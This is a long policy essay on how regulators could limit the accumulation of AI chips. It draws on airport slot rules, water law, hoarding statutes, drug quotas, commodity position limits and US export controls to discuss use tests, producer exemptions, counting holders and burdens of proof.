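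The European Commission suspended the requirement early in the pandemic. It later set it at 50% for the winter of 2021–22 and, according to Fortune (2022), proposed 64% for the summer. In December 2021, Lufthansa's chief executive, Carsten Spohr, told a German newspaper that his group would have to make 18,000 "extra, unnecessary flights" over the winter to keep its slots, as quoted in City A.M.'s *Ryanair calls on EU to ignore ghost flights claims*. Brussels Airlines, part of the group, would make 3,000 of them, according to Euronews (2022).

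Critics called these ghost flights and imagined empty planes, but Lufthansa told National Geographic that they were scheduled flights with few bookings. The Commission said that its rules did not make such flights necessary, according to FlightGlobal's *EU says Lufthansa ‘ghost flights’ unnecessary as Ryanair wades in*. Ryanair suggested that Lufthansa cut fares to fill the seats, according to Business Traveller's *Ryanair tells Lufthansa to sell seats at low fares* (2022).

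The figure of 18,000 was a forecast by an airline that wanted the rule relaxed, so it is weak evidence of how many such flights took place. But an airline can have good reason to fly a half-empty plane for one winter to keep a slot that will earn money for years.

### What would count as using a chip

The simplest rule would count a chip as in use whenever it is switched on. An inspector could easily check this, but an owner who feared losing 1,000 idle chips would leave them on.

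A stricter rule could apply the airports' 80% threshold to the share of time that each chip is busy. An owner could still meet it by running a program that multiplies random numbers and discards the results, which would be far cheaper than ghost flights. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, keeping an H100 busy for 80% of the year costs about $785 in electricity, including its share of server and cooling power, or around 2.5% of the chip's 2025 price.

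Useful output is closest to what the water courts measure. They can exclude waste because an expert can calculate how much water a field of maize consumes. A chip regulator could count only work for paying customers who are independent of the holder. This might work for a cloud company, but researchers have no customers, and many of their experiments fail. Failed experiments are still use, but an outsider may struggle to tell them from pointless computation.

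All of these measures except the first would also penalise an actor for keeping chips in reserve, unless the rule made an exception. The cluster in the earlier example needs all 10,000 of its chips to serve users by day but only 3,000 at night. If it does nothing else, its chips are busy 77% of the time, so it fails an 80% test even though it needs every chip each afternoon.

If a regulator judged a cluster by its busiest hours instead of its average, a hoarder could pass by running all its chips for one afternoon a week. The regulator might do better to exempt a stated reserve, as the Colorado trial court did with a year's supply of water. Research laboratories also need some allowance, because their chips may be busy for a month and then idle while people study the results. Averaging use over a year would be fairer to them than averaging it over a week.

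Holding chips that still lack a building or a power connection is like holding a conditional water right. The owner could keep them by showing every few months that construction was on schedule, and would have to sell them if it fell too far behind.

### Rewarding more computation

The cluster could also pass the test by computing more. It needs another 8,000 chip-hours a day, which it could get by training a model on 1,000 of its chips overnight, so a company that had never planned to train a model would have a legal reason to start. At 40% of their theoretical speed, those chips would perform about 1.1 × 10²² operations a night. After one night, the run would pass the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty requires approval, and after 88 nights it would reach the level above which the draft prohibits training.

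The main objection to a use test is that, if the aim is to slow dangerous development, it penalizes owners for leaving chips idle even though idle chips do no harm. The test suits a rule for sharing out scarce chips, because someone else could have used the idle ones.

Transferring idle chips to other companies makes this worse. If a company with 100,000 chips uses 60,000 and has to sell the rest to rivals who run them constantly, total computation rises by two-thirds. The highest bidders would probably be developers with ambitious training plans.

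A defender of the test could fairly answer that large idle stocks are dangerous too, since their owners can switch them on at any time. A hundred thousand H100s at 40% of their theoretical speed can perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, so a data centre that an inspector found idle in the evening could complete that much computation by morning. But this danger is a reason to take idle chips away from their owner, not to give them to somebody who will run them.

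### Surrendering or sealing idle chips

The regulator could instead destroy idle chips or put them in sealed storage. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran moved thousands of surplus centrifuges into storage at its Natanz plant, where international inspectors monitored them. Chips would be easier to store because they are small, an inspector can record their serial numbers, and a chip in a sealed container has no power and cannot compute.

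Destroying idle chips instead of requiring their sale would give companies a stronger incentive to keep them busy, because they would no longer receive the market price for them. A company would readily pay $785 a year per chip to run useless work if it expected the chips to be destroyed otherwise.

Sealing could avoid this if the company kept ownership of the chips, could get them back once it showed a permitted use for them, and was exempt from the use test in the meantime. Colorado's exemptions for water conservation similarly let a farmer use less water without putting his right to it at risk.

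Such generous terms, however, would let developers hoard chips legally by sealing them. A developer could store 40,000 chips to keep them from its rivals and ask for them back whenever it wanted, though the chips would lose value as newer ones came out. This might still satisfy a regulator concerned with safety, but it would undermine efforts to share out a short supply. Legislators would have to decide which aim matters more before writing the terms.

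Sealing also doesn't stop a company from keeping every chip busy with a dangerous training run, or from giving up 3,000 old chips and buying 3,000 faster ones. To slow development, a regulator would also need to limit new purchases and refuse to count dangerous training as use. Those two rules would cause most of the slowdown, and the use test would mainly remove spare capacity that someone might switch on later.

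### Buying chips to keep them from rivals

Competition law already forbids some purchases made to deprive a rival of supplies, but American courts make such cases hard to win. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), a sawmill claimed that Weyerhaeuser, a much larger timber company, had driven it out of business by overpaying for alder logs. The trial judge told the jury it could find Weyerhaeuser liable for buying more logs than it needed, or paying more than necessary, to keep the sawmill from getting logs at a fair price. The jury sided with the sawmill.

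The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach. It required the sawmill to prove that overpaying for logs had led Weyerhaeuser to sell its own products below cost, and that Weyerhaeuser had a dangerous probability of recovering the losses later. The justices reasoned that a company may bid high for innocent reasons, for instance because it has misjudged its needs or is guarding against a future shortage.

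An AI developer could give either explanation for a warehouse full of spare chips. A rival would also struggle to show how the developer would recover its losses. In the timber case, the buyer would have recovered them by paying less for logs once the competing mills had closed, but no AI developer can expect to dictate prices to Nvidia. It might instead charge its own customers more after its rivals had failed, and the Court recognised that a buyer could sometimes recover its losses this way.

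Buying something and not using it at all is riskier, especially for companies that act together. In 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of three cigarette companies for conspiring to monopolise the trade. Part of the evidence was that they had bought up cheap tobacco that makers of cheaper brands needed, and had not explained where they used it. Neither decision poses much risk to a developer that acts alone, pays the list price and runs every chip it buys, however many it buys.

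## Exemptions for those who make or supply chips

A company that makes AI chips has to hold far more of them than any hospital or developer does. If it ships 5 million chips a year, with 60 days between packaging and delivery, it has about 820,000 in stock on an ordinary day (5,000,000 × 60/365), all awaiting delivery. A limit tight enough to restrain users would shut the company down, so an accumulation limit needs an exemption for producers.

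An unrestricted exemption for chip makers and suppliers could make the limit ineffective, because some of the largest users of AI chips also design them. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPU chips, and Amazon and Microsoft have also designed AI chips. If designing a chip were enough to qualify, several of the largest holders would be exempt, and their rivals would have a reason to design chips too. Older laws on food, gold, drugs and commodities restricted similar exemptions in different ways.

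### Farmers and gold miners

The Lever Act of 1917, which judged hoarding by a holder's reasonable requirements, exempted farmers only for produce from land they owned, leased or cultivated. A farmer could accumulate or withhold any amount of that produce. He could keep 10,000 bushels of his own wheat until the price rose, but the exemption did not cover another 10,000 bought from a neighbour.

Congress could give farmers a generous exemption because the country had more than six million farms, and hardly any of them could move the price of wheat on its own. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, so exempting whatever a company makes would let the company withhold chips to raise the price, which is one of the practices hoarding laws are meant to stop.

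Favouring producers has also raised constitutional objections. In 1902 the US Supreme Court struck down an Illinois antitrust law because it exempted farm products that the producer still held. In 1940 it upheld a similar exemption in Texas, reasoning that a legislature may treat farmers and industrial companies as different problems. So a chip user who challenged a producer exemption today would probably lose, as long as the government could explain why makers need different treatment.

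President Roosevelt's Executive Order 6102 of April 1933 had a narrower exemption. It required people to hand in most of their gold coins, bullion and gold certificates by 1 May. Each person could keep $100 worth of coins and certificates, less than five ounces of gold at the official price. Businesses that used gold, such as jewellers, could keep what they needed for customary use "within a reasonable time". Miners and refiners could keep unrefined gold, plus stocks "in reasonable amounts for the usual trade requirements".

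The order thus set a numerical limit for millions of households and a standard for a much smaller group of businesses, as Kaplow's reasoning would recommend. It also treated unfinished gold more leniently than finished gold, which suggests a similar exemption for unfinished chips. A die, the piece of silicon at the centre of a chip, can't compute anything until a factory has packaged it and connected it to memory and power.

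Anyone with access to a packaging plant can turn a stock of dies into chips fairly quickly. In 2024 analysts found a die made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, although US rules bar TSMC from supplying Huawei. TSMC had made the die for another Chinese company. Government officials later told the think tank CSIS that Huawei had obtained more than two million of these dies. An exemption for unfinished chips should therefore cover dies only while they are at a factory that is finishing them for a known customer.

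### Stocks tied to sales or capacity

The 1961 narcotics treaty applies a need test to producers. Article 29 requires governments to stop drug makers from accumulating more than they need for the "normal conduct of business", given "prevailing market conditions". The second phrase protects a manufacturer whose stock builds up because customers cancel orders.

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) applied this principle by tying the stock a drug maker could hold to its sales. The DEA gives each maker of the most tightly controlled medical drugs a yearly production quota. For decades, the quota included enough to maintain a stock equal to half the maker's average yearly sales over the current and previous years. A company that sold 800 kilograms last year and expected to sell 1,000 this year could therefore keep 450. For new makers, the DEA used expected sales for the following year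 instead. If a company's stock rose above 65% of its estimated sales for the year, the DEA suspended its quota until the stock fell below 60%. The agency reduced these allowances in 2023.

This approach suits chips because the allowance scales with a company's sales, and a company that exceeds it has to pause production but doesn't have to prove that it meant no harm. However, an allowance of half a year's sales would be far too large. A maker that ships 5 million chips a year could hold 2.5 million, three times what it needs to cover 60 days between packaging and delivery.

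India bases its stock limits for food processors on the capacity of their machines. In June 2024 the government limited wheat traders to 3,000 tonnes each. A processor could instead hold 70% of its monthly installed capacity, multiplied by the number of months left in the financial year, which ends on 31 March.

A mill that can grind 1,000 tonnes a month may hold 0.7 × 1,000 × 9, or 6,300 tonnes, at the start of July, when nine months remain. At the start of January, when three months remain, the limit would have been 2,100 tonnes, but the government had by then lowered the factor to 50%, which reduced it to 1,500. The limit keeps falling until about the time of the next harvest, so the mill cannot carry a large stock into the new season in the hope of a better price.

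An inspector can check a mill's capacity without knowing its business plans. However, a mill with idle machines gets a larger allowance than it can use, so a company might keep old machines to raise its limit. Chips have no harvest, so a similar limit for a packaging plant would have to replace the remaining months with the normal time between receiving dies and shipping finished chips.

### Position limits and hedging

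Commodity markets combine a numerical cap with exemptions for producers and users who need to exceed it. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a good at a set price on a later date. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an American regulator, limits how many contracts a speculator may hold, so that nobody can corner the market. For corn in the month of delivery, the federal limit is 1,200 contracts of 5,000 bushels each, or 6 million bushels.

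A bona fide hedger may exceed the limit. Hedging means taking a futures position to offset a risk in one's ordinary business, such as a fall in the price of a crop one is growing. The governing statute protects the right of producers, middlemen and users to hedge their "legitimate anticipated business needs".

A producer's allowance depends on how much output it expects but has not yet sold. If a group of farms expects to harvest 12 million bushels of corn and has already sold 4 million at a fixed price, it may sell futures for the other 8 million, or 1,600 contracts. A user's allowance depends on how much it expects to need but has not yet bought. A cereal company that will need 12 million bushels and has bought 4 million may buy 1,600 contracts. The farms' exemption covers only selling corn futures, and the cereal company's covers only buying them.

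Both allowances depend on forecasts, which a company could exaggerate. For many years, the CFTC counted no more than twelve months of expected output or requirements. In the last five trading days of a contract, when supply is easiest to squeeze, it counted only the user's requirements for that month and the next. A chip regulator could likewise count forecasts over a shorter period when chips are scarce. That would partly offset a need test's tendency to allow larger stocks as delivery times grow.

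The hedging exemption also expanded in a way that cloud providers might imitate. In 1991 the CFTC treated J. Aron, a trading subsidiary of Goldman Sachs, as a hedger. J. Aron had promised a pension fund returns based on commodity prices and wanted to buy futures to cover that promise. J. Aron had a risk to offset, but the pension fund was only investing and had no use for the commodities. Other financial firms obtained similar exemptions, which let investors put more money into the market than the limits on speculation would have allowed.

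Congress narrowed the exemption in 2010. A dealer in such deals can now count as a hedger on a customer's behalf only if the customer would also have qualified as a hedger.

### Production under the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty mostly avoids the need for a producer exemption because it requires governments to monitor large stocks of chips rather than cap them. It would also have new chips tracked from the factory so that nobody can smuggle them to an unmonitored site.

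The treaty's drafters think they can monitor chip producers because so few companies and plants make the chips, according to notes on the production article on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book which argues that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants can run the process used for most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory in those chips. Inspectors could start with the production of HBM and dies, and the later steps of packaging, testing and server assembly.

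Under the draft treaty, governments would apply a presumption of approval to chip sales between member countries, but not to sales of chipmaking equipment. Chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for much longer. The drafters worry that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. This is a good reason to count manufacturing capacity as well as chips already held, because a country that has no finished chips but can make 5 million a year is more dangerous in the long run than one with a warehouse of ageing chips.

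The notes also include the option of banning AI chip production altogether if monitoring proves impossible. A ban would remove the need to exempt producers, but permitted work would lose the benefits of new chips, and inspectors would still have to check that factories made only other kinds of chip.

### The American exception for chip manufacturing

American export rules already include an exemption for AI chip producers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM)* lets exporters send advanced chips and related equipment without a licence to private companies that develop, produce or store them before delivery to the final customer. Neither the company nor the customer may be from China or another country under a US arms embargo, and companies controlled by foreign governments do not qualify.

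The exception began as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the bureau formally rescinded most of that rule in November 2026 but kept the exception. It still matters because the November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Malaysia, where many companies package and test their chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) confirms that the exception remains available for those countries in some circumstances.

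This exemption restricts what the recipient may do with the chips. A factory in Malaysia can receive any number of chips to test and package, but it can't use them for computing work. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives training an AI model as an example of a use the exemption does not allow. Under the version in force in February 2025, chips designed for data centres also had to come from a designer that the bureau had approved or authorised.

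Exporters must keep count of the controlled items that enter and leave each facility, and update their records at least every six months. This is a sensible check on diversion, but if 5 million chips a year pass through a plant, about 2.5 million could arrive and leave between updates.

The exception has no limit on quantity or time. A warehouse could store a million chips for three years if the exporter could show that they would eventually go to permitted customers. The same weakness applies to Japan's plutonium, since a legitimate destination with no deadline does little to limit the stock. The exception was probably meant only to keep export controls from disrupting factories, not to prevent hoarding. A legislator who used it in an accumulation limit would need to add a delivery deadline.

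### Presumptions for foundries and packagers

A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs and may not know what they are for. Even a generous exemption for producers therefore leaves the problem of identifying which of a foundry's products are AI chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries to presume that any logic chip made with a sufficiently advanced process is an AI chip for data centres unless they can show otherwise. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* lists three ways to rebut this presumption. An approved or authorised designer can attest that the chip is below the performance threshold. The foundry can package the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and verify its transistor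 count. An approved packaging company can also verify the count.

The transistor limit was 30 billion. For packaged chips without HBM, ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* gives limits of 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. An H100 has 80 billion transistors. Scheduling the increases in advance neatly addresses one way thresholds become outdated, since ordinary phone and car chips gain transistors every few years and would otherwise start to exceed the limit.

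The November 2026 rule left fewer ways to overcome the presumption. If a designer or its ultimate parent is in China, several other listed countries or the five that newly need licences, a transistor count no longer helps, and the designer itself generally has to be approved or authorised. The rule also requires a licence, whatever the destination, when a foundry or packager transfers an AI chip for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised. According to Holland & Knight, companies from some friendly countries, including Israel, cannot become authorised, so they face immediate disruption unless the bureau has already approved them.

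The effects seem to have spread beyond AI. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC paused shipments to Chinese and other designers while it checked their compliance. The affected products included chips for phones and cars, because the presumption covers manufacturing processes about ten years old. The report dates from the rule's first days and relies on an unnamed source, and the delays may be short.

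Neither version of the presumption limits how many chips a foundry may hold. An accumulation limit could use a similar presumption to decide which chips count, but the Nikkei report illustrates the risk of applying it too early. If every advanced chip in a foundry counted as an AI chip until somebody proved otherwise, a company making phone processors could exceed its limit without owning any AI chips. It would be better to apply the presumption when chips leave the factory, since the factory is one of the few places where inspectors can easily watch them.

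### A company that makes chips for itself

An integrated company, which both designs and uses chips, is the hardest case for any producer exemption. Suppose such a company receives 600,000 of its AI chips from a foundry in a year. It sells 200,000 and installs 400,000 in its own data centres. The regulator calculates that the company needs 250,000 for its own work.

Exempting the company as a whole would exempt all 600,000 of its chips. So would a Lever Act exemption, which covers only what a company produces itself. An exemption for unsold stock, read literally, would also cover the 400,000 chips the company makes for itself, because it never sells them. Only an exemption for the activity of making and selling chips would count those 400,000 toward the limit, putting the company 150,000 over it.

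American tax law offers a simple way to close this gap. A manufacturer that owes excise tax when it sells certain goods also owes it when it uses those goods itself, as though it had sold them. A chip rule could likewise treat a company as selling a chip to itself when the chip is first used for anything other than testing. From then on, the company would have to justify holding the chip under the same need test as any other user.

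The company could delay the point at which chips count towards its limit by keeping them in a warehouse, officially for sale, until its next data centre was ready. One remedy is to make it label each batch as for sale or for its own use when the batch leaves the factory. It could move chips freely from its own use to sale, but any chip it moved the other way would count from the date of manufacture. Another remedy is to count every finished chip that has been in stock for more than, say, 90 days. Position limits also restrict exemptions in one direction, since farms can use theirs only to sell.

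The definition of "testing" would cause more arguments. Chip designers have to run demanding programs on new chips to find faults, and a training run is a demanding program. If a company "tested" 10,000 chips as fast as H100s for three months at 40% of their theoretical speed, the chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 30 times the level above which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. Even 1,000 chips could reach that level in 30 days.

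The regulator could limit how many chips a company tests at once and how long it tests each one, but that would require a fixed threshold. It could instead require the company to delete any model trained during a test. Deletion would remove most of the reason to cheat, though the company would keep whatever its researchers had learned.

### A chipmaker that rents its chips back

A chipmaker can also use chips it has sold by renting them back. In 2025 Nvidia reportedly agreed to rent about 18,000 of its own chips from Lambda, a cloud company that had bought them. Nvidia also trains AI models, so it could plausibly use these chips as any other developer would.

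An exemption for the firm would cover the rented chips because Nvidia made them. This makes little sense, since the chips have left Nvidia's stock and are running a customer's work. Under either narrower exemption, they would count towards Nvidia's limit like any other rented chips, and Nvidia would have to show that it needs them.

In September 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave disclosed that Nvidia had agreed to buy, until April 2032, any capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to its customers. The initial order was worth $6.3 billion. Nvidia gets chips only when nobody else will pay for them, which is nearly the opposite of hoarding. A rule against accumulation should probably count the chips when Nvidia takes them up, not when it signs the agreement. But the regulator would need to check that CoreWeave had offered the capacity to others at a fair price.

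A maker could also exploit an exemption for unsold stock by leasing its chips instead of selling them. For decades IBM leased its tabulating machines and computers and refused to sell them, until a 1956 antitrust settlement forced it to offer them for sale. If a chipmaker did the same, all its chips would count as unsold stock, including those in use in its customers' data centres.

### A cloud provider holding chips for its customers

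A cloud provider doesn't make chips, but it has a similar claim to an exemption because most of its chips serve other companies. Suppose it has 200,000 chips. Customers have reserved 150,000 under long contracts, and on an average day they rent another 20,000 by the hour and 30,000 are idle. Counting all 200,000 would penalize the provider for having customers, but counting none would let it keep any number of chips idle or give them to its own AI laboratory.

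A better arrangement could borrow from the 2010 law on hedging. The 150,000 reserved chips would count towards the customers' limits, and the provider could leave them out of its own total only if each customer needed its share. The provider would have to justify the remaining 50,000, perhaps by showing that hourly demand had peaked at 40,000 and that the other 10,000 were a reasonable reserve. If the provider's own laboratory had reserved 80,000 of the chips, they would count as the provider's, as an integrated chipmaker's do.

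To apply this, a provider has to know how many chips each customer has from other sources. A start-up that rents 5,000 chips from one provider may already rent 5,000 from each of three other providers. The provider could ask for a signed declaration of the customer's total holdings, but only a regulator with reports from every provider could check it.

The November 2026 rule on remote access already requires exporters to look "two layers deep", as National Law Review puts it, by checking the data centre's customers. Sometimes they must also check whom those customers work for. WilmerHale explains that a licence may be necessary if a permitted customer trains models for a company in an embargoed country.

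Under a control dating from 2023, the bureau also treats chips in a data centre as "for" a restricted company if that company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50% of the total computing power, according to the test quoted by Holland & Knight. If a restricted company rents 5,100 of a provider's 10,000 chips, the bureau would treat the shipment of all 10,000 as for that company. If it rents 4,900, none would count as for it under this test, although the newer threshold for remote access could still apply.

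An all-or-nothing test can work for a licence, which a regulator either grants or refuses, but an accumulation limit needs a proportional test because it limits how many chips each company has. If a provider's largest customer has 5,100 of its 10,000 chips, the customer should be responsible for those 5,100, and the provider should remain responsible for the other 4,900.

### Exempting the firm, the activity or the stock

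The three kinds of exemption treat the same chips quite differently:

| Chips | Exempt the firm | Exempt making and selling | Exempt unsold stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips awaiting delivery to buyers | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Chips that a company designed and trains models on | Exempt | Count | Exempt |
| Chips that a maker sold and rents back | Exempt | Count | Count |
| Chips that a maker owns and leases to others | Exempt | Count, for the maker or its customers | Exempt |
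| Chips that a cloud provider bought and rents out | Count | Count, for the provider or its customers | Count |

Exempting the firm is the easiest option to administer, since the regulator needs only a list of chipmakers. It could work if no firm on the list used AI chips for anything outside its chip business. A legislator could try to ensure this by requiring integrated companies to put their chip business in a separate subsidiary. The limit would still have to count chips transferred to the rest of the group, because otherwise the parent could use the exempt subsidiary to stockpile chips for itself.

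Exempting unsold stock requires only invoices, which companies already keep. This exemption would work adequately for a company that sells everything it makes, but poorly for the integrated companies and lessors that most need watching.

An exemption for making and selling chips fits all five cases, but it requires more inspection. Inspectors have to check that chips said to be under test or for sale really are. This is easier than judging what a working cluster computes, because a chip awaiting sale should not be running at all. An inspector can check that it is in its packaging and that its serial number is on the list.

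Even this exemption should have a ceiling, or a maker could legally withhold chips to raise the price. A natural ceiling is yearly deliveries multiplied by a normal delivery time, as in the calculation at the start of this section. For a maker that delivers 5 million chips a year with a normal delivery time of 60 days, the ceiling is about 820,000. The integrated company with 600,000 chips a year could keep about 99,000 finished chips on the way to customers or to its own data centres. A new maker with no deliveries could use its signed orders instead, a stricter version of the DEA's allowance for expected sales.

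The ceiling would need some flexibility when sales collapse. A maker whose customers could not take delivery, as happened with the H200s in Hong Kong, might exceed its ceiling through no fault of its own. The DEA's remedy, suspending production, works slowly for chips because an advanced chip takes over three months to make. A company producing 5 million a year would receive at least another 1.25 million after it stopped ordering. The regulator could let it keep the excess for a fixed period if it offered the chips to other permitted buyers at the market price. If nobody bought them at that price, the chips would no longer be scarce, and preventing hoarding would not be a reason to take them away. A safety regulator would still want them sealed or under inspection until they were sold.

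## Whose chips count, and who must prove the need

Every accumulation limit needs a definition of the holder, the person or group whose chips the regulator adds together. Depending on the definition, the same company can be counted as having 20,000 chips or 40,000. The law must also settle who loses if the evidence that a holder needs its chips is unclear, which should depend partly on how much inspectors can check.

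### Owning, possessing, controlling and renting

A company owns a chip if it has legal title to it, and possesses it if the chip is in a building the company runs. It controls the chip if it can decide what the chip computes, and rents it if it pays someone else to use it. A university with two servers in its basement owns, possesses and controls its chips, but in a large data centre these roles often belong to different companies. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule's scheme for approving data centres accounted for cases where one party owns the building, another owns the chips, and others guard the site, protect its computers or use the computing power.

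Suppose a technology group called Alder has a data centre with 20,000 H100s and has rented out 6,000 of them to a bank for three years. It leases a second data centre along with the 12,000 H100s inside, which belong to a finance company. It also rents 5,000 more from a cloud provider.

| Chips | Number | Owns | Possesses | Controls | Rents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own data centre, own work | 14,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
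| Own data centre, rented to the bank | 6,000 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Leased data centre | 12,000 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud provider's data centre | 5,000 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alder's total | 37,000 | 20,000 | 32,000 | 31,000 | 17,000 |

Ownership is the easiest of these to check, because it leaves invoices and contracts, but it is also the easiest to avoid. Alder could halve its total by selling 10,000 chips to a finance company and renting them back the same day, while still using every chip.

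A limit based on possession would apply mostly to data centre operators. According to the notes on chip consolidation on If Anyone Builds It, owners of small clusters may have to move their chips into a larger facility and keep using them remotely. Under a possession test, the facility's operator would count as holding all these chips, although it had gained no computing power.

Control is the best basis for counting chips for most purposes, because whoever decides what a chip computes gets the benefit and can do the harm. Idle chips, such as unopened stock in a warehouse, need a separate rule because nobody is directing their work. A simple solution is to give every chip exactly one holder: whoever has the right to direct its work or, if nobody else has that right, its owner. Under this rule, Alder holds 31,000 chips and the bank holds 6,000.

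An accumulation limit could count rented chips toward the customer's total but require the data centre to report them. Similarly, the November 2026 rule on remote access can require a data centre to get a licence because of who its customers are.

### Which companies belong to the group

Alder also owns 40% of a laboratory with 8,000 H100s and appoints most of its directors. Whether those chips count depends on which companies the law treats as one group.

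One American test depends on where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is. They therefore need a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, just as they do to supply the parent in Beijing. Crowell & Moring (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed this requirement in May 2026, after the bureau's retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule had left exporters unsure.

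The bureau's Affiliates Rule of September 2025 uses a percentage of ownership instead. The Entity List names foreign companies and other parties that exporters may not freely supply. Its restrictions did not previously apply to unlisted subsidiaries of listed companies. Under the rule, they apply automatically to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50%, directly or through other companies.

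The rule adds together the stakes that listed companies hold in a business, so stakes of 30% and 20% held by two of them are enough to bring it under the rule, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026). However, the rule ignores control, so a listed company could own 49% of a business and run it through board seats without automatically triggering the rule.

The Affiliates Rule is not currently in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it for one year from 10 November 2025. In exchange, China suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). On 9 November 2026, the bureau extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the rule itself has not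 changed, so its requirements will return after that date unless the bureau acts again.

An accumulation limit could not use the 50% test unchanged. The Affiliates Rule only determines whether a restriction applies to a company, while a limit has to assign a number of chips to each holder. If two companies each own half of a joint venture with 10,000 chips, a 50% test would add all 10,000 to both totals. Dividing the chips in proportion to ownership avoids this double counting but creates a way around the limit. Ten companies could each own a tenth of a venture with 100,000 chips, and each would be counted as holding only 10,000. It would be better to treat a venture that no single company controls as a separate holder.

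A 50% test would also exclude Alder's laboratory, although Alder can effectively decide what the laboratory's chips compute. A limit should therefore include companies that the holder controls as well as those it mostly owns, which brings Alder's total to 39,000. It should also include domestic companies, which the Affiliates Rule leaves out.

Control is harder to prove, though, because influence over a board may rest on private agreements. The CFTC's position limits for commodity traders reduce this problem by using a low ownership threshold. A trader generally has to count the positions of any company in which it owns 10% or more, unless the two trade independently and neither knows of the other's trading decisions. The Affiliates Rule similarly makes the exporter resolve doubts about ownership. According to Mondaq, an exporter that knows a listed party owns part of its customer, but not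 how much, must find out or apply for a licence.

Law firms' summaries of the November 2026 rule describe its threshold differently. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rented 400 H100s in the same foreign data centre, they would exceed the threshold together but not separately. Holland & Knight describes the threshold as applying to computing power provided to restricted "companies", which suggests that officials would add the two together. Katten describes it as applying to "a" restricted company, and advises data centres to track the computing power of each customer group across linked sites. An accumulation limit should follow Katten's method, because unrelated companies that rent chips in the same data centre are not one holder.

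### Who loses if the evidence is unclear

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. This matters a lot for a need test because reasonable forecasts of need can differ by a factor of three.

The law could require the regulator to prove that a company has more chips than it needs, as prosecutors must under section 102 of the Defense Production Act. It could instead require the company to prove its need before buying, as China did for H200s. As a compromise, the law could presume that chips above a set number are excess and let the company rebut the presumption.

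Suppose 100 companies want to keep their chips. Eighty need them, 20 do not, and the evidence is clear for half of each group. That leaves 50 unclear cases, made up of 40 companies that need their chips and ten that don't. Suppose also that ten of these 50 companies are above the number that triggers the presumption, and that six of those ten do not need their chips. Each arrangement then produces different mistakes:

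| Who must prove the case | Companies that wrongly lose chips | Companies that wrongly keep chips |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator, always | 0 | 10 |
| The company, always | 40 | 0 |
| The company above the trigger, the regulator below it | 4 | 4 |

If wrongly taking a company's chips and wrongly letting it keep them did equal harm, making every company prove its need would be by far the worst arrangement. It would be better than making the regulator prove every excess only if wrongly letting a company keep its chips did more than four times as much harm as wrongly taking them. Someone who thinks spare chips could help build a catastrophic AI will readily accept that ratio. The ratio is harder to defend in a law against hoarding, where the harm is usually that another buyer has to wait.

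The presumption produces the fewest mistakes in this example because large holders are more likely to have chips they don't need. If eight of the ten companies above the trigger needed their chips, the same proportion as among the other 40, the presumption would produce 16 mistakes instead of eight, more than if the regulator had to prove every case. A trigger might still be worthwhile, because mistakes about large holders involve more chips and because no regulator could investigate every small company.

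A company that has to prove its need before buying loses money while it waits, even if the need is real. At the rental price of $2 per chip per hour assumed earlier, waiting three months for 10,000 chips costs about $43 million. If the regulator has to prove excess after the purchase, the delay puts everyone else at risk, because a company with a dangerous plan may finish its training run before the case ends.

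The company should have to produce evidence even if the regulator bears the burden of persuasion, because the company knows its own contracts, software and plans far better than the regulator. American federal courts treat producing evidence and persuading the court as separate duties. In most civil cases, a presumption only requires the party it works against to produce some evidence to rebut it, and the burden of persuasion doesn't move. If a chip law used this kind of presumption, a company could rebut it with a plausible business plan, and the regulator would then have to prove the plan wrong.

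The presumption of excess should also apply only to orders to give up chips. In an American criminal trial, the prosecution must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, so it could not rely on the presumption to convict anyone.

The EU's AI Act already uses a number in this way. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains that the developer then has extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission decides.

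*Hardware-Level Governance* objects that this number is fixed while the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. As with the FCC's spectrum screen, an outdated trigger does less harm than an outdated cap, but the regulator must hear from many companies that nobody meant to examine.

### The American plan of March 2026

In March 2026 the US Commerce Department was considering an export plan that would require larger buyers to disclose and promise more. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes three tiers, measured in Nvidia GB300 chips. One GB300 is equivalent to about two and a half H100s.

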